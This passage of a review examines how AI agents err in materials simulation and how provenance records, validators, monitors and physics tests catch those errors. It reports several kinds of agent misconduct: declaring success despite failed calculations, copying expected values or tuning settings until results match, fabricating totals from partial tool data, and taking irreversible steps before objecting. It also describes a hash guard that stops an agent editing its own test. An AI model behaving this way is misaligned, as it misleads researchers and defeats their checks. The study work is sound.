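The same losses would do harm in a materials search. If a database returns only the first 100 of 140 competing phases, the convex hull that the agent builds from them may be too high, which makes the candidate look more stable than it is. The agent could also receive a calculated band gap without the name of the DFT approximation used. The error in the gap depends heavily on that approximation, so the agent can't tell how far to trust the value.

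### Wrong settings, units and files

An agent's own mistakes also often produce wrong results without any warning. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an agent for astrophysics, on 14 calculations with CAMB, a standard cosmology program. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined the accuracy of the settings and the results. CMBAgent averaged 0.85 when it could consult the program's documentation and close to zero when it couldn't. Its main failure was writing code that ran normally but returned believable, inaccurate results.

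Rawat and Flek looked for unit errors by looking for curves with the right shape but the wrong height, which can result from a missing conversion factor. Similar mistakes are easy to make with crystal energies, because some programs report them per cell and others per atom. Any sensible screen would reject a compound that is 0.6 eV per atom above the hull. But if the agent assumes that the figure is for the whole cell and divides it by the cell's 12 atoms, the compound appears to be only 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, which many screens would accept.

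CMBAgent also attempted four research problems, some of which had a trap. One asked for the present expansion rate of the universe from supernova data that can't determine it without an independent measure of distance, which a careful analyst would point out. Across these problems, the agent frequently returned physically inconsistent estimates without detecting the inconsistency.

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turns 15 recently published materials simulation studies into 94 tasks. In 30 of them the agent prepares input files for a computationally demanding simulation, in 29 it analyses outputs computed in advance, and in 35 it runs a less demanding calculation itself. Fixed rules compare the agent's answer with a reference calculation, and the agent passes a task only if every check succeeds.

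Preparing inputs was the hardest of the three kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the input tasks and 97% of each of the other two kinds. In the input tasks, an agent never runs the simulation, so it receives no error message when a file is wrong. All 18 software mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found in their main analysis of single tasks occurred in the input tasks.

Some of these mistakes would be obvious as soon as the program started, such as when agents gave two element names to a program that needed six. Others would be harder to notice. One task involved two atomically thin layers held together by van der Waals forces, which common DFT approximations describe badly. All four agents in the detailed comparison left out the standard correction, and the simulation would have run without it. In another task, three of the four left a label out of the material file for chromium nitride,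 so the program would have built only one of the two sets of chromium atoms that the magnetic model needed.

The four agents used three language models, and each of these mistakes appeared with at least two of the models. In repeated runs of the element-name task, three agents made the same mistake all 15 times. Zhang and colleagues think the agents made these mistakes because they lacked practical knowledge that manuals leave out. A second agent asked to review the first one's files might well lack the same knowledge, just as two potentials trained on the same data can make the same errors.

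### Long workflows and simple compounding

Zhang and colleagues also joined related tasks into eight workflows, seven with three stages and one with four. The agent starts from the initial inputs, runs every simulation itself and has five hours to reach the final result. Its instructions either describe the method (full guidance) or give the goal and leave out much of the method (reduced guidance). Only 52 of the 94 single tasks have a reduced version that differs from the full one, so the table shows those 52 separately.

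| Model | All 94 tasks, full guidance | 52 tasks, full | 52 tasks, reduced | Workflows, full | Workflows, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 96% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 96% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68% | 62% | 60% | 54% | 33% |
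| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 65% | 60% | 67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66% | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |

A ninth model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 63% of the single tasks, mainly because it ran out of time. It passed 91% when Zhang and colleagues gave it more time on the tasks it hadn't finished.

The simple pⁿ formula predicts these workflow results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46 of the 52 single tasks (88%) with either full or reduced guidance, so the formula predicts that it would complete all three steps of a workflow 69% of the time. It actually completed 92% of its workflow runs with full guidance and 75% with reduced guidance. For Gemini 4 Argon, the formula predicts 84% at both guidance levels, but the model completed 100% with full guidance and 88% with reduced guidance. For GLM-5.3 with full guidance, the formula predicts 28%, but the model completed 67%.

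Part of the gap arises because the benchmark grades a workflow on its final quantities, whereas many single tasks check every important setting. Agents in a workflow can also correct their mistakes, because they run each program and see when an input fails. pⁿ does not account for this recovery. The same model can therefore have a higher error rate on an isolated step than on that step inside a longer job.

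Agents are much worse at repairing scientific mistakes, because a poor choice of physics rarely triggers an error message. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation. When guidance was reduced, the three models' combined failures rose from 2 to 12 of 72 workflow runs, but only from 11 to 12 of 156 single-task runs. Zhang and colleagues classed 11 of the 12 workflow failures under reduced guidance as scientific errors, meaning either a wrong physical choice or a right one carried out wrongly. The numbers are small, and each workflow ran only three times per model and condition, so one difficult workflow could account for several of the failures.

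The strongest models have little trouble with long chains alone, but they struggle when they must also decide how to do the science at each stage. Searches for new materials normally require this, because the user supplies a target and the agent chooses the methods. Weaker models also have trouble with length. Of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 26 failed workflow runs, 11 hit the five-hour limit.

### Ignoring a warning

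One of the workflows shows that an agent can have evidence of an error and still continue. The agent has to calculate the magnetic couplings in chromium nitride, which describe how strongly its magnetic atoms influence one another. It runs a DFT calculation, converts the result into orbitals that should each be concentrated around an atom, and uses those orbitals to calculate the couplings.

The conversion program prints how far the orbitals spread out. In successful runs, the spread was 25 to 28 square ångströms. In nine of the 15 failed runs, the agent had chosen unsuitable settings, and either the spread was between 105 and 215 square ångströms or part of the conversion did not converge. The program printed the bad figure in all nine runs, but the agent went on to the next step each time without changing the settings. The resulting couplings were wrong by as much as 116%.

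Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers learn to recognise such figures through practice and seldom write the knowledge down, so language models have little chance to learn it. The agents may also have overlooked that part of a long output. In either case, the program's output contained a fairly clear warning, though it was an unusual number rather than an error message. The planted errors in the arithmetic tests came with no such warning.

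The agents could also have stopped and told the user that the calculation had gone wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to stop, using 263 pairs of everyday computer tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent should go ahead and another in which a small change, such as a failed tool or conflicting evidence, means that it should refuse or ask a question. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks only weakly predicted whether it would stop when it should. Some agents took an irreversible step before raising an objection. In a laboratory, such an agent could order a synthesis before reporting a problem.

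### Declaring success

An agent that has made a mistake may still report that everything worked. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* using AutoMat, a set of 85 claims from ten published papers. The agent receives a claim and the paper, sometimes with code or data, and has up to 72 hours to reproduce the result. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 53%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 23%.

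These models date from early 2026, and the CompMat-Bench results suggest that newer ones would do considerably better. Zhang and colleagues also counted at least 31 claims from a single paper, so AutoMat covers a narrower range than its size implies. Agents succeeded on 37–71% of claims when they had the original code or data, but all except Opus had success rates near zero when they had to work out the procedure from the paper. In a third group of claims, where the simulations were already finished and agents mainly had to interpret the outputs, they succeeded on only 36–45%, so correct tool outputs did not ensure a correct conclusion.

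The agents' most common fault was leaving out part of the procedure, such as a relaxation. They also departed from the required method by using the wrong units, the wrong data or an unsuitable approximation for the atoms' inner electrons. In 9% of the Opus runs, the agent was overconfident, for instance declaring success despite large numerical errors or a failed calculation. In 7%, its reasoning was circular, meaning it copied the expected value from the paper or adjusted the settings until the result matched. Both rates were above 20% for Kimi K2.5. A language model assigned these labels and agreed only moderately with human experts, so the percentages are rough estimates.

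A more rigid procedure made the agent overconfident less often but left its overall performance about the same. Huang and colleagues built a version that had to plan first, then prepare the software, run each step under the control of ordinary code and assess the results in a fresh session. It was overconfident in 11% of runs, compared with 20% for Claude Code running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it had technical failures in 40% of runs, compared with 29% for Claude Code.

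One AutoMat run reproduced a published accuracy figure almost exactly, but the agent had calculated it on a different selection of the data, so the match did not test the paper's conclusion. A search for new materials has no published answer to match, but the user's request can also give the agent a target value. An agent looking for materials with a band gap near 2 eV can try several predictors, settings or relaxed structures for each candidate and report whichever combination gives 2 eV. The candidate could then be a false positive even though every number in the report is a real tool output.

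## Automatic checks on values, files and claims

An agent often fails to detect a bad value, and telling it to verify its tools' outputs helps only a little. Developers have therefore written separate programs to check an agent's work. The simplest ones test whether a tool produced each reported number. Others inspect files before a calculation starts, compare the final answer with the tools' outputs, or test whether a finished result obeys the laws of physics.

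### Where a number came from

Crystalyse, the agent that Nduma and colleagues built, keeps a provenance record of every value a tool returns, along with its unit, the tool's name, the time and a hash of the output. A hash is a short string computed from the output. It changes if even one character of the output changes, so recomputing it shows whether the output has changed since the tool produced it.

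Before an answer reaches the user, a program called the render gate finds the numbers in it and sorts them into six categories, such as material properties, derived values and values from the literature. A material property must match a recorded value to within 0.001, so the gate can catch an energy that the language model made up, even if it looks reasonable.

In a test on 50 prompts, no response directly reported a material property without a record, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Seven responses contained other untraced numbers, which Nduma and colleagues considered harmless. The Crystalyse documentation describes the gate as blocking unsupported numbers, but during the test it only logged violations. The result therefore shows that this agent rarely invented properties, but not how well the gate would stop an agent that did. In a smaller test with eight scenarios,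 the gate flagged eight numbers, all of them false alarms.

Nduma and colleagues also report that the agent went from passing 16 of 28 adversarial prompts (57%) to passing 24 (86%). This rise is weak evidence about the gate, because it came from rewriting the agent's instructions three times. Many of the prompts tested something else, such as whether the agent would refuse to design explosives. The second rewrite added provenance tracking, and the score went up by two prompts.

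An invented number can also match a record by chance. Suppose a search has stored 150 energies above hull, distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 0.2 eV per atom. An invented value in that range has a 78% chance of lying within 0.001 eV per atom of one of them. A strong check therefore has to match the material and the property as well as the number.

Values that the agent calculates itself are harder to trace. The gate can't follow a calculation back to its inputs, so it flags quantities such as battery capacity even when the arithmetic is legitimate. A proper check would be useful here, because the arithmetic may contain an assumption. In one demonstration, the agent gave the sodium battery material Na₃V₂(PO₄)₂F₃ a capacity of 193 milliampere-hours per gram. The formula is

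capacity = 26,801 × z / M

where M is the mass of one mole in grams, here about 418, and z is the number of sodium ions that each formula unit releases. The reported figure requires z = 3, so all the sodium would have to leave the crystal. Cells normally use only about two of the three ions, which gives 128. The agent chose z, so a record of tool outputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

Another demonstration reported a band gap of 1.95 eV for Cs₂AgBiBr₆, although none of the four tools connected to the agent predicts band gaps. The value matches a published measurement of this compound, so it probably came from the literature or the language model's memory.

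### Right number, wrong label

Nduma and colleagues' diamond example shows that a fully traceable number can be wrong. The agent reported a formation energy of −7.96 eV per atom, with a valid record. Diamond is pure carbon, so its formation energy is the energy difference between diamond and graphite, about 0.02 eV per atom. The agent also put diamond 9 meV per atom above the hull. For a pure element, formation energy and energy above hull are the same quantity, but the two reported values have opposite signs and differ in size by a factor of almost 900.

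The figure of −7.96 looks like the energy of diamond relative to separate carbon atoms. The same mistake probably affects a demonstration with potassium, yttrium, zirconium and oxygen, which reported formation energies of around −6.4 eV per atom for K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂. Textbook heats of formation for the three metals' oxides imply about −3.3 for this compound. The documentation labels the energy step's output "MACE formation energies", so the agent may have copied a wrong label from its own software. The energies above hull come from a separate comparison and may be unaffected, but a user who compared −6.4 with formation energies in a database would think the oxide was extraordinarily stable.

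Errors like this can be the main problem once agents copy numbers reliably. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings, then checked whether each reported number matched its source and, separately, whether it referred to what the agent claimed. When asked how many shares a group of investment firms held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filing listed as the holding of one firm. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

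| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number matches its source | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Number refers to what the agent claimed | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Share of failing claims with a right number but wrong meaning | 82% | 77% | 68% |

The last row includes cases where the arithmetic was correct but the inputs were wrong. Without those cases, the shares are 54–72%. An expert reviewed a sample and found that the automatic scoring made mistakes in both directions, so the percentages are approximate.

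A materials record would need to store the exact crystal structure, property and method behind each number, and whether the value is per atom or per cell. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of provenance in agents, also recommends linking each tool call to its inputs and to every later step that used its output. A program could then detect, for instance, that a reported energy belongs to the structure before relaxation. For diamond, a simple rule is enough, because a pure element's formation energy must equal its energy above hull.

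### Contracts and validators

DFT calculations often have several stages. To find a crystal's density of states (how many electron states exist at each energy), a program first calculates the electron density and saves it to a file, which a second calculation uses as its starting point. If the agent points the second calculation at an old file, the program can run normally and return a wrong answer.

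In *LatticeMind*, Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by making the agent write a contract before any calculation begins. The contract lists the stages, the files that each stage must use and produce, and the checks that must pass. The agent then writes the input files, and a set of validators tests them against the contract and the rules of the DFT program. The validators check for problems such as unsupported settings, missing files and badly formed structures. If a check fails, the agent receives the specific error and has up to three attempts to repair the file. The calculation starts only after every check has passed.

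Vegh and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases with each of three cheaper language models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6). All 132 runs reproduced the reference values, so the result didn't require the strongest model available. The files passed the checks without repair in 119 runs and needed one repair in the other 13.

Vegh and colleagues ran 23 of the harder cases three times each with GPT-5.4-mini, changing the system each time to find out which parts mattered.

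| Version | Runs passed, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 69 (100%) |
| Without the contract | 60 (87%) |
| Without the DFT program's documentation | 58 (84%) |
| Without repair | 55 (80%) |
| Repair only after a failed calculation | 49 (71%) |
| Without validators | 40 (58%) |
| Language model with documentation only | 1 (1%) |
| Language model alone | 0 (0%) |

Validators made the largest difference, partly because the repair step depends on their error messages. The usual design for such agents, which attempts repair after a calculation fails, succeeded in only 71% of runs. Its repair step started in 14 runs and fixed five, so it apparently never started in 11 of the 20 runs that failed. A missing stage, for example, doesn't always produce an error message. This design also used about twice as many tokens (units of text that the model processes) per successful run, 102,000 compared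 with 49,000.

The approach also worked with VASP, a more widely used DFT program, where it passed all 19 cases. Without the contract and validators, the same language model wrote VASP files that ran in seven of the 19 cases, but it never linked the stages correctly in the 13 cases that required passing an electron density from one stage to the next.

These are strong results for preparing files, but Vegh and colleagues designed both the validators and the benchmark, and adapted its cases from tutorials and standard templates. They also note that a valid set of files doesn't guarantee valid physics. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some agents left out the van der Waals correction for a layered material. Their files would probably have passed these validators unless someone had written a rule requiring the correction. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes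 a similar limit in control systems, where filters that stop unsafe actions can block only the violations their own model can predict.

Some developers add physical rules. In *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), an agent prepares simulations that combine several kinds of physics, and separate checks test whether the setup is physically consistent and matches the requested experiment. The agent repaired each of three planted defects with a single edit and left the sound input files unchanged. Three defects are too few to estimate how often the agent would repair such defects.

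Chen and colleagues tested whether their agent for screening metal–organic frameworks would detect wrong results from its validators, the programs that check crystal structures. They made batches of 200 files and changed some of the results, so that bad structures passed or good ones failed without an error message. After each validator ran, the agent compared the number of rejections with the usual range and, if the number looked unusual, reran the validator on a sample of files.

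The agent scored a balanced accuracy of 0.92, which is the average of its success rates on faulty and sound batches. A simpler agent with the same tools scored 0.82, and a language model that couldn't rerun anything missed almost all the faults. But every faulty batch had at least one count outside the usual range. If a validator wrongly accepted two or three structures in a large batch, the counts might look normal, and the agent would have no reason to investigate.

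### A second model as monitor

A monitor checks an agent's work in progress and can prompt the agent to correct a mistake. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a monitor that combined ordinary code with a language model stronger than the agents it monitored. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and set up a tool fault in each run. The fault could be a timeout, a refused permission or an incomplete result.

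Across 2,100 such runs without a monitor, agents answered correctly in 45.6% and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

Fabrication in this sense includes presenting a partial total as complete, as well as inventing a number. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file. The agents usually accepted incomplete or malformed data, repeating the call at most once in 91% of runs.

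After an error appears, the monitor's language model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits an answer, code looks for the reported values in the tools' outputs and recalculates any sum, count or average from the retrieved data. The language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If any check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

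| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the language model's final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Admitted failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Fabricated, partial-data faults only | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The code was essential. In an early version, Kaynar and colleagues only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The final monitor still rejected some correct answers because its recalculation step misidentified the quantity the task required, for example when the answer was a converted total.

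The monitor helped least with partial data, the most dangerous fault. It starts supervising only after an error, and a truncated result looks like a success, so the monitor took no action in 224 of 324 such runs. Comparing the answer with the tools' outputs doesn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows.

The same would happen if a materials database left out some competing phases, because the convex hull would still be consistent with the phases the database did return. If the database also reported how many phases it holds, a simple validator could compare that total with the number returned and stop the hull calculation when they differ.

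Earlier checks may be more effective than a check on the final answer. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Checks at every stage reduced the spread of errors by 82%, compared with 19% for checks on the final output. But the two approaches used different detection methods, so timing can't explain the whole difference.

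### Tests against physical laws

A physical law can expose a wrong result even when nobody knows the right answer. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, used this idea in a system that simulates how crystal grains grow in copper. As large grains absorb smaller ones, the number of grains N falls over time t according to

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number and k is a constant. Plotting 1/N against time should therefore give a straight line. An agent called the Skeptic tests each completed simulation against this law and other physical constraints.

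The system wrote valid input files for all 25 benchmark tasks. Nineteen simulations finished with measurable grain growth, and 15 of those passed the physical tests. A check on the files alone would have accepted all 25. Manna and colleagues traced the failures to two defects in the program that writes the inputs.

They also ran 1,000 simulations and calculated the activation energy (the energy barrier to grain growth) from the growth rates. The result was 0.228 eV, close to the 0.230 eV they had entered. This is good evidence that the simulation used its input properly, but it can't show whether 0.230 eV is correct for copper.

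Conservation of energy can expose a bad machine-learned potential. In *MLIPilot*, Osaro, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) let an agent train potentials and tested each one in a simulation where the total energy should stay constant. One longer training run reduced the average energy error from 21.9 to 19.6 meV per atom, but in the simulation the total energy drifted by 6.6 meV per atom every picosecond. After 12 picoseconds, the drift would be as large as the atoms' entire thermal energy at room temperature.

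The system rejected this potential because the drift exceeded a fixed limit of 4 meV per atom per picosecond. It would have rejected the potential even without this limit, because the overall score had also got worse. The limit would matter for a potential whose other scores were good enough to outweigh a large drift. The system also computes a hash of the test code at the start and verifies it before every test, so the agent can't improve its score by editing the test.

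A potential can conserve energy and still be inaccurate, because conservation only requires the forces to match the slope of the predicted energy surface, even if that surface is wrong. A potential that makes the surface too soft could easily pass a check for energy conservation.

Checking whether a simulation conserves energy can reveal some errors that are otherwise hard to notice. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a 3-femtosecond time step, which corrupts the results without crashing the simulation. According to the paper, such errors leave no trace in the output and can be found only by inspecting the script. That seems too pessimistic for the time step, because a short test at constant energy would often show that it was too long.

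Materials screens could use even simpler tests. For example, doubling a crystal's repeating cell shouldn't change any per-atom value. If an agent wrongly divided a per-atom energy of 0.6 eV by the 12 atoms in the cell, it would get 0.05 eV. With a doubled cell it would get 0.025 eV, and the mismatch would expose the error.

A program can also check a heat capacity calculation by counting vibrational modes. A crystal's heat capacity depends on its vibrations, and a cell with N atoms has 3N modes for each wavelength and direction. Chen and colleagues calculated heat capacities for their carbon-capture candidates without first relaxing the structures with the potential. Some modes therefore had imaginary frequencies, a sign that the atoms weren't at an energy minimum, and the calculation omitted those modes. They estimate that including them would raise the heat capacities by 12–61%. Counting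 the modes could have flagged the problem before the agent used the values to simulate the industrial process.

### Recomputing the result

Repeating a calculation catches only errors that don't recur, so it can't expose a predictor's own mistakes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a validator that replays an agent's tool calls in a simulator and compares the agent's answer with the correct outputs. An answer fails if the agent copied a value from a corrupted output. The validator and human annotators disagreed on 18 verdicts. The replayed outputs supported the validator in 16 of them and the annotators in none.

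A different method can test assumptions in the original calculation. Chen and colleagues first estimated how much carbon dioxide each material could hold by inserting gas molecules at random positions in its pores, which does not test whether the gas can get in. They then simulated each framework's motion with a machine-learned potential. In SOYZOY, one of the 11 candidates, the openings stayed narrower than 3.05 ångströms, the effective diameter of an oxygen atom in carbon dioxide. The cavities could hold several molecules, but the gas might not be able to reach them. Each simulation recorded only 25 picoseconds, so rare wider openings could still let some gas through.

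For stability, the equivalent is a DFT calculation, for as many candidates as the budget allows, or a potential with different training data.

### Which errors get through

Using several checks helps only if they test different things. A provenance record and the monitor's search for reported values are both ways to find numbers that no tool returned, so using both adds fairly little. Validators and physical tests overlap less, as the *AutoMOOSE* results show.

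The table shows what each check can catch. Some entries are inferred from how the check works, because nobody has tested every combination. None of the checks catches the errors in the last three rows. For example, if an agent claims that an ordered version of a known disordered oxide is a new material, the claim is wrong even if the energy is traceable, the files are valid and a second calculation agrees.

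| Error | Provenance record | Contract and validators | Monitor | Physical tests | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that no tool returned | Yes | No | Usually | If it breaks a law | If it is far enough off |
| Real number with the wrong label or unit | Only if the record includes its meaning | If a rule covers it | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Wrong or outdated file | Only if the record includes inputs | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | If it starts from the right file |
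| Missing database entries | No | If they compare counts | Rarely | No | If it uses a fuller database |
| Unsuitable approximation | No | If a rule covers it | Rarely | Sometimes | If it uses better physics |
| Predictor error on an unfamiliar crystal | No | No | No | Only some large errors | If its errors are different |
| Best result chosen from many attempts | Only if someone reviews every call | No | No | No | Often |
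| Error that the second method shares | No | No | No | No | No |
| Known disordered material reported as new | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stable crystal that nobody can make | No | No | No | No | No |

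## Setting thresholds and spending the verification budget

Recalculating a result with a better method catches errors that simpler checks miss, but few searches have enough computing time to run a DFT calculation for every candidate. According to *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one, the capacity for checking limits the rate of discovery, and generating candidates faster helps very little. A search therefore needs a cut-off for advancing candidates and a way to choose which ones to check.

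### What a cut-off decides

Loosening a cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The example pool used to illustrate the selection effect shows how quickly this happens. Its true energies above hull average 150 meV per atom with a spread of 100 meV per atom, and the predictor's typical error is 30 meV per atom. About 668 of 10,000 candidates are truly stable, meaning on or below the hull.

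| Cut-off (meV/atom) | Accepted | Stable among them | Precision | Recall | Chance of stability exactly at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 277 | 268 | 97% | 40% | 88% |
| −20 | 517 | 443 | 86% | 66% | 58% |
| 0 | 754 | 549 | 73% | 82% | 33% |
| +20 | 1,065 | 620 | 58% | 93% | 14% |
| +50 | 1,691 | 661 | 39% | 99% | 2% |

With a cut-off of zero, 73% of the accepted candidates are stable, but that average is raised by candidates far below the cut-off. A candidate predicted at exactly zero has only a 33% chance of being stable. Loosening the cut-off from 0 to +20 adds 311 candidates, of which only 71 are stable, so the choice is whether finding those 71 justifies testing 240 unstable ones.

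The usual cut-offs serve different purposes. A cut-off of zero selects crystals for which no known mixture of phases has a lower energy. *DAMi* (2026), which fine-tunes a crystal generator, applies this cut-off strictly, counting only crystals with a predicted energy below the hull. A cut-off of 50 meV per atom allows for errors in the energies and for mildly metastable crystals, so it suits a search for compounds that a chemist might be able to make.

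Looser cut-offs work best as a first filter. *MatLLMSearch* (2025), in which language models evolve crystal structures over several generations, runs DFT on structures with a predicted energy less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. This is reasonable because DFT will remove many of the false positives. A cut-off of 200 meV, the limit for Crystalyse's "metastable" label, removes little more than hopeless candidates and would accept 68% of the example pool.

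A cut-off of zero is very sensitive to gaps in the hull. In *CrystalJev*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated 8,000 new candidates and ran DFT on 100 that a potential ranked as most likely to be stable. Against the Materials Project's hull, 98 were stable, but only 52 were after Kang and colleagues added competing phases from the Alexandria database.

A looser cut-off doesn't always solve the problem. Kang and colleagues used SCAN, a more advanced DFT approximation, to recalculate the local hulls for 18 candidates whose stability depended on the choice of energy correction. Twelve of the 18 went from stable to unstable with a cut-off of zero, and 10 still did with a cut-off of 50 meV.

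### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a find is worth V, and an attempt to make the material costs C whether or not it succeeds. If the candidate's chance of being good is p, the expected gain from the attempt is pV − C. The attempt is worthwhile when

p > C/V

In the example pool, if an attempt costs a third of a find's value, the cut-off should be about zero, where p is 33%. It should rise to +20 if an attempt costs a seventh of a find's value, and fall to −50 if it costs 88% of that value.

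Any cut-off therefore implies a ratio between the cost of an attempt and the value of a find, even if nobody chose the cut-off with that ratio in mind. Kang and colleagues worked out this ratio for models in the Matbench Discovery benchmark. For potentials trained only on Materials Project data, a cut-off of zero is best only if an attempt costs between 18% and 48% of a find's value. When an attempt cost 70% of a find's value, choosing candidates by probability instead was worth a median of 12.8 extra finds per 1,000 candidates.

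DFT usually comes before a more expensive step, such as synthesis, so a search can discard a candidate, attempt it directly or run DFT first. Set the value of a find to 1, the cost of an attempt to c and the cost of DFT to k, and assume that DFT settles whether the candidate is good. The expected gains are then:

- discard: 0
- attempt directly: p − c
- run DFT, then attempt only if the result is good: p(1 − c) − k

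Checking a candidate with DFT is better than discarding it when p, the chance that it is a find, is above k/(1 − c), and better than attempting it directly when p is below 1 − k/c. Here c is the cost of an attempt and k the cost of a DFT calculation, both as fractions of the value of a find. If an attempt costs half the value of a find and a DFT calculation costs a twentieth, DFT is worthwhile when p is between 10% and 90%. In the example pool, this range covers predictions from about −54 to +27 meV per atom, or roughly 930 of the 10,000 candidates.

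The upper limit should be used with some caution when an agent runs the search, because p usually covers only the predictor's errors. A DFT run that starts from the original structure can also reveal that the agent passed on the wrong file, so it may be worth running even when the predictor's confidence is 95%.

Kang and colleagues tested the three-way rule on the benchmark with the same costs. For seven potentials, it produced the equivalent of 58–66 finds per 1,000 candidates after subtracting costs. Running DFT on every candidate with a predicted energy at or below the hull produced 47–64, and running it on all candidates produced 27.

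The order of checks also matters when the budget is small. Many searches rank candidates and check from the top down. Kang and colleagues simulated a search that could relax only 10% of its candidates, counting each attempt as a loss of half the value of a find. Starting with the most probable candidates gave at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing every candidate, because the search would have attempted those candidates anyway. Starting with candidates whose chance was closest to 50% gave about 76%. In the example pool, those are the candidates predicted at about −14 meV.

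This result assumes that a laboratory can attempt candidates it hasn't checked. If the laboratory requires a DFT result before every attempt, it makes sense to check the top-ranked candidates first, because only checked candidates can become finds.

### From a predicted energy to a probability

These rules need calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the candidates given a 30% chance of being stable turn out to be stable. A fairly small experiment can convert predicted energies into such probabilities. A researcher draws a random sample from the pool, runs DFT on it and fits a curve that gives the share of stable crystals at each predicted energy. Kang and colleagues found that 200 DFT results were enough for a nearly optimal curve with a typical potential.

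They also derived a formula for the shape of the curve near the hull. If a predictor returns the value t, then

P(stable) = Φ((b − κs² − t)/s)

Here b is the predictor's average error near the hull, s is the spread of its errors, κ describes how quickly candidates become more common as their energy rises, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In Riebesell and colleagues' benchmark crystals, κ is 14.5 per eV. The invented pool has almost the same slope near the hull, 15 per eV, so its 33% chance that a candidate predicted at zero is stable is realistic. For the benchmark crystals, Kang and colleagues calculate 34% for an unbiased predictor with the same 30 meV error.

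Real potentials vary widely around this figure. Among crystals predicted to lie within 5 meV per atom of the hull, 19–46% were stable when the potential was trained only on Materials Project data, and 37–57% when it was trained on larger collections. An agent that switches potentials without changing the cut-off therefore changes its risk of accepting an unstable crystal.

A calibration curve fitted to old candidates may not suit new ones. Kang and colleagues recorded their forecasts before running DFT on 1,984 random candidates from the new pool. Only 5.7% were stable, and forecasts calibrated on the benchmark were too high by 0.9–2.2 percentage points. A laboratory relying on them would have expected 16–39% more stable candidates than there were. After the team recalibrated on 595 of the new DFT results, the errors on the remaining candidates ranged from −0.9 to 0.8 points.

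Statistical corrections that needed no new DFT results were less reliable. One left an error of up to 1.4 points, and another overcorrected by up to 2.5 points. When Kang and colleagues recalibrated on only 25 results, the forecast usually got worse unless they limited how much recalibration could change it. A few hundred calculations on randomly chosen candidates are a reasonable minimum when stable candidates are this rare.

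### Disagreement between models

Disagreement among several potentials is a useful measure of uncertainty when their errors differ. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes an ensemble of six large potentials applied to crystal defects. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between the potentials' disagreement and their error was 0.88 for energies and 0.70 for forces.

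Errors that all the models share don't produce disagreement among them. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, measured the effect on small molecules. They ranked predictions by likely error in two ways to decide which to send to DFT. One ranking used the disagreement among three potentials, and the other used a small network trained on earlier DFT results to recognize molecular shapes that tend to cause errors. They scored each ranking from 0 (no better than random) to 1 (perfect).

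On one dataset, disagreement among the three potentials scored only 0.14–0.27, while the network scored 0.82–0.89. The potentials had all been trained on data from a different DFT method, so they agreed on answers that were wrong by the dataset's method. Where the methods matched more closely, a trained combination of the disagreement signals did slightly better than the network, but those molecules were also larger, so the closer match may not fully explain the result.

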